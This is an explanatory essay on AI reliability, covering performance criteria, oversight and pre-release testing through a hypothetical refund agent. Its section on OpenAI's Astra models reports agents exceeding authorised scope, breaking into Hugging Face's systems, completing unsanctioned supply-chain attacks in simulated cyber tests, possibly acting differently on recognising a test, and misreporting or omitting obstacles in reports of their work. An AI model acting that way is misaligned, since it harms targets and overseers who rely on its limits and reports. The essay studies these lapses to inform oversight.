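# Reliability in deployed AI: performance criteria and timely human intervention

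## What the reliability principle asks for

Reliability is one of the principles that companies, armed forces and regulators apply to deployed AI systems. Engineers used the term long before AI to describe, for example, a pump that does its job for a stated time under stated conditions. Organisations that apply the idea to AI usually require that someone measure the system's performance against criteria fixed in advance, and that people be able to intervene in time when it falls short.

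A hypothetical online retailer runs a customer-service agent, an AI system that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little or no human direction between steps. The agent handles 20,000 chats a day and can issue refunds. The retailer required it to handle at least 95 per cent of chats correctly, and it handled 98 per cent correctly in a test on past chats. At full volume, the other 2 per cent comes to 400 chats a day, mostly with minor errors such as a wrong opening time. Then the retailer shortens its returns window from 60 days to 30, and nobody updates the policy document the agent uses. The agent now issues about 200 refunds a day that it should refuse, averaging $40 each. Its score falls from 98 per cent to 97, which is still above the criterion. The operations team checks the totals once a week, and by then the agent has issued about 1,400 of these refunds, worth about $56,000.

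The retailer measured the agent by its average performance across old chats, which followed the old policy. That average gave a mistaken refund the same weight as a wrong opening time. Staff who dealt with individual customers may well have noticed an odd refund on the first day, but they could not stop the problem because they had no power over the policy document. The people who had that power did not look until the end of the week.

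### Measurement, intervention or both

The most general wording comes from *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the AI Risk Management Framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It uses a definition from ISO, the international standards body, which says a reliable item can "perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval, under given conditions". Anyone who adopts that definition has to specify the requirement, what counts as a failure, the period and the conditions. The retailer in the example specified only the requirement. NIST leaves the choice of metrics and thresholds to human judgment.

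NIST is more tentative about intervention. It recommends ongoing testing or monitoring as the usual way to assess reliability, and adds that organisations "may need to include human intervention" where a system cannot detect or correct its own errors. It covers the ability to shut a system down separately, under safety. So under reliability, NIST mainly asks for measurement. NIST is revising the framework, and the wording may change.

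Microsoft (2022) asks for both in far more detail in the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, the rulebook for its product teams. A team must define reliable and safe behaviour for its system in writing and state which error rates it will accept. It must also state the operating conditions, meaning the range of inputs, users and environments within which those rates should hold. If no design can prevent a predictable failure, the team must build a fallback and estimate how long people will need to invoke it. For unforeseen failures, it must record how long it would take to roll back the whole system, and how long it would take to switch off a single feature everywhere.

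A separate goal in the same standard requires that overseers, the people assigned to watch the system and intervene, understand when and how to override or interrupt it. The team must then test whether they can do so, using a near-final version of the system in realistic conditions. This is the standard's most demanding requirement because the overseers themselves can fail the test.

Microsoft sets no maximum for any of these times, however, so a team could record that a rollback takes nine days and still satisfy that clause. A team that misses its own release criteria for oversight must agree with its reviewers on a plan for managing the gap, but missing them does not automatically stop the release.

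Microsoft has since rebuilt the standard. Its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes a set of core requirements, with extra ones for particular scenarios, and a move from assessment at release towards continuous governance. Microsoft made these changes partly because of agents, which were involved in over 30 per cent of the more than 450 sensitive cases it reviewed between July 2025 and June 2026. It now offers customers approval gates for agents' sensitive or irreversible actions, and records of what agents have done so that an administrator can intervene when something looks wrong.

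Defence ministries have tended to put performance criteria and human intervention under separate principles. In the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), the Reliability principle requires systems to "perform as expected, within acceptable performance parameters". The ministry must keep reviewing and testing those parameters, particularly when a system learns in service or moves to a new context. Under the Responsibility principle, officials must define the means of human control, and nobody should accept responsibility for a system without control in proportion to its risks. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) still cites the 2022 principles, with more detailed directives added in 2024.

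The US Defense Department made a similar division in the principles it adopted in 2020. Its "reliable" principle calls for well-defined uses and for testing within those uses throughout a system's life. Its "governable" principle calls for the ability to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. The division is reasonable, but a project team has to connect the two parts itself. If one person is responsible for the performance figures and another for shutting the system down, someone has to make sure the second person learns of a bad figure.

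### What EU law will require, and from when

The European Union has written both demands into law for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15 of the AI Act, these systems must achieve and maintain appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle, and providers must declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. Those people must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its outputs, and stop it. They must also stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, read Article 14 as a remedy for the residual risks that technical safeguards cannot eliminate.

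These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, credit assessment, education and law enforcement. It postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts.

One reason for the delay was the lack of harmonised standards, the technical documents that give providers who follow them a legal presumption of compliance. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), which its research service updated in October 2026, one standard had been published by then, on quality management, and the rest were still in development. Companies therefore have no harmonised standard to consult on what "appropriate" accuracy means under Article 15.

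On 20 November, lawyers writing in Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gave the same two dates. They warned companies not to plan for a further extension, because the legislators chose fixed dates and did not tie them to the arrival of the standards. They also described an important transitional rule, under which a high-risk system already on the market before the date that applies to it comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards.

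A shop's refund agent seems to fall under neither annex, so the retailer would have no duties under Articles 14 and 15. It would still have to tell customers that they are talking to an AI system, a duty in force since August 2026. If the same retailer ranked job applicants with AI, Articles 14 and 15 would apply, and having a manager sign off at the end might not change that. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, as lawyers summarise it in Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), classification depends on the system's real influence on the decision, so a system can still be high-risk when a human formally decides last.

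### Accuracy, robustness and safety

Accuracy, in the ISO definition that NIST quotes, is closeness to the true or accepted value. A tester can measure it in an afternoon, but reliability also depends on how a system performs over time and across conditions. Two refund agents might each get 98 per cent of a month's 600,000 chats right, which leaves 12,000 mistakes. The first agent's mistakes are scattered through the month. The second makes nearly all of its mistakes on four Sunday nights, about 3,000 each night, because it guesses when the order database is down for maintenance. The two are equally accurate, but customers who write to the second agent on a Sunday night can't rely on its answers. Average accuracy also doesn't show whether an agent gives the same answer when the same request comes in twice, so researchers at Princeton measure consistency separately.

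Robustness is how well a system performs outside the conditions covered by its performance claims. Suppose the retailer built and tested its agent for English, and a customer writes in Portuguese. A robust agent handles the request or passes the chat to a member of staff, while a brittle one makes up a returns policy. *Reliability for AI in UK Defence*, a training card produced with the British defence laboratory Dstl, makes the same distinction, with reliability applying inside the defined parameters and robustness beyond the intended design.

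That boundary depends on what the documentation declares in scope. A retailer that used to promise service in Portuguese, and did it badly, can declare the language out of scope, and its reliability figure will improve even though the agent hasn't changed. Microsoft's 2022 standard permits this, since a team that cannot meet its criteria has to reassess the intended uses, but the team must then tell customers which uses are unsupported. Without that disclosure, a reliability figure is almost useless to a buyer.

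A safe system does not, under defined conditions, endanger life, health, property or the environment. An agent that freezes in every fifth chat is unreliable but, for a shop, fairly safe. The worrying case is an agent that reliably gives dangerous advice, such as telling every owner of a recalled heater, promptly and in the approved words, to keep using it until the replacement arrives.

The heater agent meets its criteria, but reliability doesn't test whether the criteria are good ones. It only compares what a system does with what somebody required of it. If a company sets an agent to talk customers out of valid claims and it succeeds in 99 per cent of chats, the agent is highly reliable at a harmful task. An overseer who judges it only by the company's criteria will intervene when it pays a valid claim. A check on the task has to come from somewhere else. NIST treats reliability as necessary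 for trustworthy AI and lists safety, fairness and other characteristics alongside it. Microsoft requires an impact assessment before development starts, and the UK Ministry of Defence puts every new weapon through a legal review.

### Where the person stands

"Human oversight" can mean at least three arrangements. In the first, a person approves each action, so a system that proposes a refund waits for approval before issuing it. In the second, the system acts on its own while a person watches and steps in when something looks wrong. In the third, a person reviews totals afterwards and changes how the system will behave in future. Practitioners often call the first two "human in the loop" and "human on the loop".

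These approaches require very different amounts of staff time. Say 2,000 of the retailer's 20,000 daily chats end in a refund. At 90 seconds per approval, that is 50 hours of work a day, or seven people on eight-hour shifts, and customers have to wait. Nobody can watch every chat, because about 14 arrive each minute around the clock, so the watcher depends on whatever alerts the system raises. Reviewing totals might take an analyst an hour each morning. A daily review that listed refunds separately could have limited the loss from the returns-window mistake to $8,000 instead of $56,000.

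Organisations can mix the positions. For example, requiring approval for refunds above $200 puts a person in the first position for a few actions and leaves the rest to the second or third. The UK Ministry of Defence argues that neither of the first two positions is workable for some systems. A ship under attack from hypersonic weapons may need defences that detect the threat and open fire faster than a human could react. People would then exercise control in advance, by setting the system's operating limits. The ministry counts this as satisfactory human control, and its point about reaction times is hard to dispute. But such control depends almost entirely on the quality of those limits and of the testing behind them.

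The 2026 framework by Gaube, Langer, Miller and 17 co-authors, which grew out of a research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany, defines oversight in a way that covers all of these positions. Oversight is a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Under this definition, a clerk who happens to spot an error is not an overseer, because nobody assigned the clerk that job. A supervisor who is assigned the job and has a dashboard still counts as an overseer without any means of preventing harm, but is ineffective.

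They then separate three layers of oversight by what the people in each can change:

- In the real-time layer, someone halts, modifies or overrides a single output before it does harm. Their example is a radiologist who corrects an AI-written report on one patient.
- In the systemic layer, developers or managers look at behaviour over many cases and retrain or redesign the system, or alter the work around it.
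- In the compliance layer, someone enforces the rules and contracts, as when a hospital's compliance officer orders retraining on the strength of patient reports.

Approving and watching both belong to the real-time layer, while someone who reviews totals usually works in one of the other layers. People who cannot solve a problem in their own layer can pass it to another. The retailer lacked this handoff. A staff member who reversed one wrong refund on the first day would have acted properly in the real-time layer, but the next 199 would still have gone out because no report reached the people who maintained the policy document.

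Gaube and colleagues also list what oversight requires. The overseer must have the right information, notice it and interpret it correctly. The overseer then needs the authority and skill to act, and an action that is feasible at that moment. An organisation that assigns responsibility without these conditions creates an illusion of control, and the overseer takes the blame for failures they could not have prevented.

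The framework is analytical, and its support so far is modest. Its creators filled in their template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, this revealed a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the job to the other. Finding such a risk on paper is useful, but it does not establish that an organisation using the template will suffer less harm, and experiments on overseers give reason for caution about how many errors people catch. The framework's creators also concede that real-time oversight may be infeasible where many agents interact.

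### From criteria to correction

The two demands meet in a loop of six steps, which the refund agent can illustrate.

1. Write criteria. A performance criterion consists of a metric, a threshold, the conditions under which it holds and what follows if the system misses it. The retailer might decide that on any one day no more than 10 of the 2,000 refunds may breach the current policy, and that above this number refunds pause.
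2. Test. Before release, the retailer runs the agent against that criterion, and includes a change of policy among the test cases.
3. Monitor. After release, staff watch for drift, a change in performance that comes from changes in the inputs, the surroundings or the system itself. The new returns window is a change in the surroundings.
4. Escalate. The system passes a single case to a person, for instance any refund on a purchase more than 30 days old.
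5. Intervene. A person corrects, overrides, pauses, stops, undoes or takes over. Noticing, deciding and acting must all fit into the time budget, the interval between the first sign of a failure and the harm it causes. If refunds reach the customer's card in ten minutes, the budget for any one of them is under ten minutes.
6. Correct. Someone repairs the cause, here the outdated policy document, and revises the criterion that let the mistake through. The new criterion needs a new test, so the work returns to the first step.

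Some steps take longer than others. A supervisor can pause refunds in seconds if the retailer has built the switch, but correcting a policy document may take an afternoon of rewriting and another of testing. The retailer must decide beforehand how the agent will handle refund requests in the meantime. Engineers call this the fallback state, the condition a system enters when it cannot continue and no person has yet responded.

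## How performance criteria are written

The retailer first required the agent to handle 95 per cent of chats correctly but did not define "correctly", so two managers reading the same chat records could have disagreed about whether the agent had met the requirement. After losing $56,000 to outdated refunds, the retailer rewrote its criteria from scratch.

### From intended use to threshold

The team starts with the intended use, because that determines which failures matter. NIST's *Measure*, part of the playbook for the agency's risk framework, likewise advises that what to measure depends on the purpose, audience and needs of the evaluation. Here the agent is meant to answer questions about orders, deliveries and returns, and to issue refunds of up to $200 without approval. The team can list failures from that description, such as a false delivery date, the refusal of a valid refund, or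 a refund that goes to the wrong account. A purpose like "improve customer service" would be too vague to produce such a list.

The team then specifies the operating conditions. The retailer claims its figures only for chats in English, from customers with an order on record, while the order database is running. Some customers will still write in Portuguese or during maintenance, so the team also requires the agent to pass those chats to staff.

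The team then chooses the unit of work it will count, which can change the error rate tenfold. Suppose the agent handles 20,000 chats a day and sends an average of ten messages in each. If 800 chats contain one wrong message each, the agent is wrong in 4 per cent of chats but only 0.4 per cent of messages, and a vendor could truthfully advertise 99.6 per cent accuracy. The retailer counts whole chats because a customer who reads nine true messages and one false refund date still leaves with the wrong date.

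The team's metric is the share of chats resolved wrongly. A chat counts as wrong if the agent says something false about an order or a policy, does something the policy forbids, or withholds something the customer is due. Staff grade a random sample each day against the policy in force that day, which would have exposed the returns-window mistake. Handovers to staff don't count as wrong, so an agent that handed over every chat would have a perfect score. The team therefore tracks handovers separately.

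Setting the threshold means judging how much failure the use can tolerate, which depends largely on whether a person checks the output before it takes effect. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) point out that an agent that succeeds on 90 per cent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable if it works alone. Nobody reviews the refund agent's answers before customers read them, so the retailer sets the limit at 4 per cent.

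Published criteria often don't set a numerical threshold. Consumer Reports' *Reliability and Operational Integrity*, a set of standards for AI financial products, calls for "limited or no performance degradation" as a conversation grows longer, but a bank and its critics could interpret "limited" differently. Other criteria in the standards don't need a number. For example, customers must be able to reach all core account functions through a channel without AI when the system fails, and a tester can check whether that channel exists. The ban on made-up financial figures is harder to test. Taken literally, it sets a limit of zero, and no finite test can show that a system will never invent a balance.

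### Why severe failures need their own limit

A 4 per cent limit on errors allows the agent to get 800 of 20,000 chats wrong each day. The retailer can tolerate 800 wrong opening times, but the limit as it stands would also permit 800 refunds to strangers. If 200 refunds a day went to the wrong accounts, that would be one refund in ten but only 1 per cent of chats. An agent that was also wrong in another 2 per cent of chats would have an error rate of 3 per cent and still meet the criterion.

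One remedy is to weight failures by severity, as Rabanser and colleagues do in their safety score. They give each task that breaks a rule the weight of its worst violation: 0.25 for low severity, 0.5 for medium and 1 for high. The score is then

safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation × average weight of those violations).

An agent that commits a low-severity violation in 4 per cent of chats scores 1 − (0.04 × 0.25) = 0.99. An agent that commits a high-severity violation in 1 per cent of chats gets the same score, 1 − (0.01 × 1) = 0.99. At the retailer's volume, this means 800 low-severity violations lower the score as much as 200 high-severity ones. Different weights would change that ratio, but some number of low-severity violations would always count the same as one high-severity violation.

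Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall reliability average because the average would hide rare catastrophes, and they set a hard constraint against any decline in safety. A company with a product in service can do the equivalent by setting a separate limit for each class of failure. The retailer classes failures as minor (such as a wrong opening time), serious (such as a refund that breaches policy) or severe (such as a refund to the wrong account).

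That last class has appeared in tests. The Princeton group tested 15 models, partly on τ-bench, a simulation of customer service in which agents change bookings and issue refunds. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation across all the models, though the newest models broke the rules much less often and high-severity violations were rare. A language model did the judging, which the researchers list as a weakness.

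The retailer allows at most 1 in 1,000 refunds to reach the wrong account. At 2,000 refunds a day averaging $40, that is two errors a day, or $80. The sum is small, but each error leaves a customer without money they are owed, and a cluster of errors could mean that someone has learned how to get the agent to change payment details. If the limit were zero, the retailer would have to stop all refunds at the first mistyped account number.

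### Better than what?

A threshold needs to be justified, usually by comparison. *Measuring Reliability*, another of the British defence training cards made with Dstl, requires an AI system to be at least as reliable as the people or established method it replaces. The card also allows different thresholds for the same kind of system, with a much higher standard in combat than in training.

Suppose the retailer's graders find errors in 5 per cent of the chats handled by human staff. A limit of 4 per cent would then require the agent to perform slightly better than staff. The comparison is fair only if the same graders apply the same policy to similar chats. If staff handle angry customers while the agent answers questions about opening times, the error rates show very little about which is more reliable. Even a fair comparison of averages doesn't show how often the same mistake recurs. Each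 employee makes different mistakes, whereas an agent with one outdated document repeats the same mistake in every chat that involves it.

Comparison with the previous system is easier because the old figures already exist. It shows whether an upgrade helped, but not whether the old system was good enough. For severe failures, engineers often prefer an absolute limit that doesn't depend on past performance. Rabanser and colleagues cite the US Federal Aviation Administration's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. The retailer's wrong-account limit is also absolute, so it doesn't depend on how often staff used to mistype a number.

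### What follows a miss

NIST recommends that organisations define acceptable limits for a system and the correction to make when it goes outside them. Otherwise, staff have to meet to decide on a correction. The retailer's criteria therefore end with instructions for what to do when a limit is missed. The criteria apply under the operating conditions above, at 20,000 chats and about 2,000 refunds a day.

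| What staff count | Limit | At full volume | What follows a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chats resolved wrongly | 4% of chats | 800 a day; 24,000 in 30 days | After a day above 800, the operations manager looks for the cause the same day. If the 30-day total passes 24,000, the team makes no changes to the agent except repairs |
| Refunds that breach current policy | 10 on any one day | 10 of about 2,000 | Refunds pause until someone repairs the cause |
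| Refunds paid to the wrong account | 1 in 1,000 refunds over 30 days | 60 of about 60,000 | Staff trace every one. Refunds pause after more than five in a day or 60 in 30 days |

The threshold of five a day allows for chance. An agent that misdirected an average of exactly two refunds a day, at random, would still exceed five on about one day in 60. If the retailer paused refunds at the third misdirected one, chance alone would cause a pause on about one day in three.

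### Error budgets

The 30-day limit in the first row comes from software operations, where engineers have long had to decide how much failure to accept from a website. They measure a quantity such as availability, called a service-level indicator, and set a target for it over a fixed period, called a service-level objective. If the objective is for a site to be available 99.9 per cent of the time over 30 days, the remaining 0.1 per cent, or about 43 minutes of downtime, is the error budget.

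An error budget lets developers decide how cautious to be by calculation rather than argument. While some of the budget remains, they may release new features and accept that a few will break something. Once they have used it up, they stop adding features and work on reliability until the figures recover.

The refund agent's objective is that at least 96 per cent of chats avoid a wrong resolution. It handles 600,000 chats over 30 days, so its budget is 24,000 wrong ones. An agent that is wrong in 2 per cent of chats uses 400 of these a day and finishes the period with half its budget left. The team might use some of the remainder to trial a new version. If the new version handles 1,000 chats a day and gets 10 per cent of them wrong, it produces 100 wrong chats where the old one would have produced 20, so the trial uses an extra 80 of the budget each day.

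The same calculation shows how urgent a problem is. If a fault makes the agent get 10 per cent of all chats wrong, it makes 2,000 errors a day and a full budget lasts 12 days. If it gets every chat wrong, the budget lasts 29 hours.

The method fits AI imperfectly. Software can detect that a website is down within seconds, but nobody knows that a chat was wrong until someone grades it or a customer complains. The retailer can therefore only estimate how much of its budget it has used, and the estimate's precision depends on how many chats staff grade. A 30-day total can also hide a bad night. An agent that makes 3,000 mistakes on each of four Sunday nights uses only half the budget, so the retailer also has a daily limit. Finally, a budget makes sense only for failures that the retailer can accept in exchange for progress, so it should not cover refunds to the wrong account, even to allow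 a product trial.

### How criteria go wrong

The person who decides which answers count as right can be mistaken. When Cuadron and colleagues checked τ-bench's 50 original airline tasks in 2025, they found errors in 24 of them, including wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. If all 24 had failed a correct solution, a perfect agent would have scored 52 per cent. Rabanser and colleagues therefore used only the other 26 tasks. When they compared the two sets, accuracy was significantly higher on the clean one for every kind of agent they tried. Their measure of how well agents' confidence matches their accuracy also improved, because an agent that is confident and correct looks overconfident if the key is wrong.

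Programming tests have had the same problem. OpenAI's audits in 2026 found flawed tests in SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two sets of software tasks that developers use to compare models. A program grades these tasks, so if it checks for a function name that the task never mentioned, it will reject a working fix that uses a different name.

Small errors in an answer key matter most when a criterion allows few errors. Suppose the refund agent is wrong in 3 per cent of chats, and the graders also fail 2 per cent of its good ones. They will record about 990 wrong chats a day instead of 600, and the agent will be marked as failing a criterion that it met. The retailer's old key, based on the 60-day policy, would have caused the opposite error by marking the 200 forbidden refunds a day as correct.

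Another difficulty is that what people care about is often hard to measure, so they measure something related to it. The retailer would like to know whether customers' problems are solved, but it would be much easier to count chats after which the customer doesn't write again within a day. Customers also stop writing when they give up, so a team that tunes the agent to raise this count may end up with an agent that makes more customers give up. Rabanser and colleagues warn that a team could also raise its scores on their metrics without fixing the underlying failures. The retailer can reasonably keep the count if staff also grade a sample of the chats that had no follow-up.

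Some work has no single right answer. Many different replies to a complaint about a broken lamp might all be good. *Measuring Reliability* lists fluency, coherence, diversity and fit with the user's intent as measures for generated content, but a fluent and coherent reply can still promise a refund that the shop won't pay. It helps to separate the parts that staff can check, such as whether the reply states the right deadline, from the parts that need judgment. For the parts that need judgment, the retailer can make a short list of points a good reply must cover and have two people grade the same replies. If they disagree about one reply in ten, whether the agent meets a 4 per cent limit will depend as much on who does the grading as on the agent.

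Finally, a team can change the criterion once it knows the result. Suppose the agent gets 4.6 per cent wrong a week before a planned launch. Someone might propose raising the limit to 5 per cent because human staff got 5 per cent wrong. The team could also keep the number and make a less visible change, such as counting abandoned chats as resolved or excluding Sunday nights from the operating conditions. Sometimes a revision is right because the first threshold was a guess. The retailer can allow for that by having someone outside the project approve any change and by reporting the result against both the old and new limits. NIST also advises teams to record the metrics they considered and rejected, which makes a late switch easier to spot.

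### A standard that stopped a release

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October, after internal tests found that it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. According to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*, the model sometimes continued a task without asking the user's permission, used external tools when that was unsafe, and misreported what it had or hadn't done. It was also less prone to giving up on hard tasks, which OpenAI calls "model laziness", so a criterion that rewarded only completed tasks would have favoured it. But an agent that tries harder to finish a task is also more likely to exceed its limits.

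Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on scope and authorisation, and on how it tells users about the work it has done. This describes what the standard covers, but the exact tests the model failed and the numerical threshold, if there was one, are not public.

OpenAI has published more about the model's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model obeys restrictions and whether it deceives users. The launch announcement, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, describes a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. GPT-6 Astra went beyond the authorised target in 0 per cent of cases, against 48 per cent for the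 earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that Sol ran without production safeguards but not whether Astra did, so the two figures may not be strictly comparable.

The UK's AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra in simulated cyber operations with OpenAI's standard safeguards off. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that the model completed an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target relies on, in 29.2 per cent of runs. In some tests it continued after being told explicitly that anything not listed was out of scope. The institute cautioned that the model may have behaved differently because it recognised the simulation. Even so, "stays within scope" means little as a criterion unless it specifies the task, the safeguards and the instructions.

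As a criterion should require after a miss, OpenAI then held the model back and, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, planned to investigate the regression and keep refining the underlying model. On 17 November it released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports, along with a lighter model, GPT-6.2 Sol.

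The new models have a weakness in the same area. The AI commentator thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that both performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, "but were more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work". OpenAI says it is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). So OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 partly because of how it reported its work, and seven weeks later released GPT-6.2, which reports its work less fully than the last public version. The two decisions may be consistent, since omitting an obstacle can be much less serious than misstating one's actions, and GPT-6.2 may have met the standard that GPT-6.1 failed. OpenAI may also have lowered the standard. Outsiders can't tell, because they don't know what it was. Withholding GPT-6.1 is good evidence that a company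 will sometimes put a standard ahead of a launch date, but when the threshold isn't public, outsiders have to rely on the company's word about whether a model met it.

### Criteria for systems that can do almost anything

The refund agent has a narrow job, but the language model inside it can also write poems, draft contracts and debug software. Critics of fixed criteria argue that nobody can list all the conditions such a model will operate in or test it on every task, and that people will use it in ways its developer didn't anticipate. If they are right, a score on any fixed set of tasks is weak evidence of how well the model will handle the next request.

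Performance criteria apply to a particular use of a model rather than to the model itself. A retailer that uses a model to issue refunds needs to know how often the model, with the retailer's policy document and tools, sends money to the wrong account. A second company could use the same model to draft advertisements that an editor checks, and reasonably accept a failure rate of 10 per cent. NIST advises assessing how far a measurement in one context carries over to another. That advice applies here because a developer's benchmark score is at best a reason to try the model for refunds.

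The retailer's chat box is still open to any request, and some customers will ask for medical advice or help with homework. The retailer can't write a criterion for each of these subjects, but it can write one that covers them all, for instance that the agent should decline or hand over at least 99 per cent of requests outside its job. Staff can test this with a varied set of such requests, though they won't think of every one.

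So the reply seems right for companies that deploy a model for a particular job. It helps much less with a developer that offers a general assistant to the public, because users decide what to do with the assistant after its release. Such a developer can still set criteria for conduct that matters in nearly every use, such as following the user's instructions and reporting honestly on the work done, as OpenAI did for GPT-6.1 Astra. But whether a model meets even these general criteria can depend heavily on the conditions the tester chooses. GPT-6 Astra's result was 0 per cent in one test of scope and 29.2 per cent in another.

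## Testing a system against its criteria before release

The retailer allows at most 1 in 1,000 refunds to reach the wrong account. Before launch, the team has the agent issue 500 trial refunds to simulated customers, and every one reaches the right account. This is weak evidence that the agent meets the limit, because an agent that misdirects 1 refund in 500, twice the limit, would still have about a 37 per cent chance of completing 500 trials without a mistake.

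### How many trials a claim needs

Suppose the agent misdirects a share p of its refunds, and each trial is independent of the others. One refund goes right with probability 1 − p, so n refunds in a row go right with probability (1 − p)^n. The team wants a test long enough that an agent at the limit would seldom pass it by luck. Statisticians conventionally set that chance at 5 per cent, so the test must satisfy

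(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p). Since ln 0.05 is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is about −p for small p, the minimum n is about 3/p. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, this approximation gives 3,000 trials without a failure, and the exact formula gives 2,995. The limit on refunds that breach policy, 10 in 2,000, is five times higher, so 598 trials without a failure would support it.

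An agent can misdirect one refund and still pass, but the test has to be longer. It takes about 4,740 trials to leave an agent at the limit only a 5 per cent chance of making one error or none. Allowing two errors takes about 6,300. The team has to choose its plan before it starts. If it plans for 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then carries on to 4,740, it has given the agent two chances to pass, and an agent at the limit will pass about 7.6 per cent of the time.

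A test that allows no failures also rejects good agents too often. An agent that misdirects only 1 refund in 3,000, a third of the permitted rate, would fail the 2,995-trial test 63 per cent of the time. To pass it 95 per cent of the time, an agent would have to misdirect no more than about 1 refund in 58,000. Good agents fail less often if the test is longer and allows some errors. If the team runs 15,700 trials and allows nine errors, an agent at the permitted rate still passes only about 5 per cent of the time, but the agent with 1 error in 3,000 passes at least 95 per cent of the time.

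Testing for common failures takes far fewer trials. The retailer also requires that the agent resolve no more than 4 per cent of chats wrongly. If staff grade 100 trial chats and find two wrong, the true rate could plausibly lie between 0.2 and 7 per cent, so the agent might still exceed the limit. If they grade 1,000 and find 20 wrong, the range narrows to between 1.2 and 3.1 per cent, and the agent passes. Grading these chats is slow because a person has to read each one to know whether the agent described the returns policy correctly, whereas a program can check thousands of refunds by comparing account numbers.

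These calculations assume independent trials. Suppose the team writes 100 customer scripts and runs each 30 times, for 3,000 trials. If the agent goes wrong only when a customer has two cards on file, and none of the scripts includes such a customer, repeating them won't reveal the fault. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)ρ), where n is the total number of trials, m is the number of runs per script and ρ measures how alike the results of the same script are, from 0 to 1. If ρ is 0.5, the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 194 independent ones, and seeing no failures supports an upper limit on the failure rate of only about 1.5 per cent. If ρ is 1, they are equivalent to 100. The team would learn much more from running 3,000 different scripts once each.

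By the same reasoning, showing that self-driving cars are safe would take an impractical amount of test driving. *Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016), a report for the US research organisation RAND, starts from the death rate on American roads, about 1.09 per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by that rate gives 275 million miles, the distance self-driving cars would have to cover without a death to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that they are no more deadly than human drivers. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the cars' death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot establish safety by test driving alone and need other methods as well.

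A refund agent is easier to test, because the limit is far looser and the team can run thousands of simulated chats overnight. But the team will change the agent far more often than a carmaker changes its brakes. Strictly speaking, each change of model, prompt or tool makes the agent a new system, and the old version's clean trials don't count towards it.

### One success, or success every time

Running the same script repeatedly is a poor way to find rare failures, but it does show whether the agent gives the same result each time. Developers summarise repeated runs in two ways. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k runs of a task succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. For a task on which the agent succeeds with probability p,

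pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k, and pass^k = p^k.

The tester works these out for each task and then averages over the tasks. Averaging first would hide the difference between an agent that solves every task 90 per cent of the time and one that always solves the same nine tasks in ten but never solves the tenth.

| | Erratic agent | Steady agent |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 90% | 90% |
| Pass@8 | Almost 100% | 90% |
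| Pass^8 | 43% | 90% |

Pass@8 ranks the erratic agent higher, which suits a programmer who can generate eight drafts and run a test to find the one that works. A customer asking for a refund gets one attempt, and the next customer with the same problem expects the same decision, so pass^8 gives the right ranking for that use. The steady agent is also easier to manage, since staff can find the task it always fails and take it over.

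With a limited number of runs, raising the observed success rate to the power k overstates pass^k. If an agent succeeds in four of five runs, squaring 0.8 gives an estimate of 0.64 for pass^2. But only six of the ten possible pairs of runs contain two successes, so the better estimate is 0.60.

Scores on this stricter measure are still modest. *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, by the data and evaluation company Toloka, reports a test of 18 models on routine business tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, running at maximum reasoning effort, came first with a pass^5 of 52 per cent. An agent equally likely to succeed at every task would need to succeed in about 88 per cent of single runs to get that score, but GPT-5.5 reached only about 60 per cent even on the most generous scoring. It therefore seems closer to the steady agent, with a large group of tasks that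 it nearly always fails. Toloka sells services to companies that build agents, and its test does not cover models released since.

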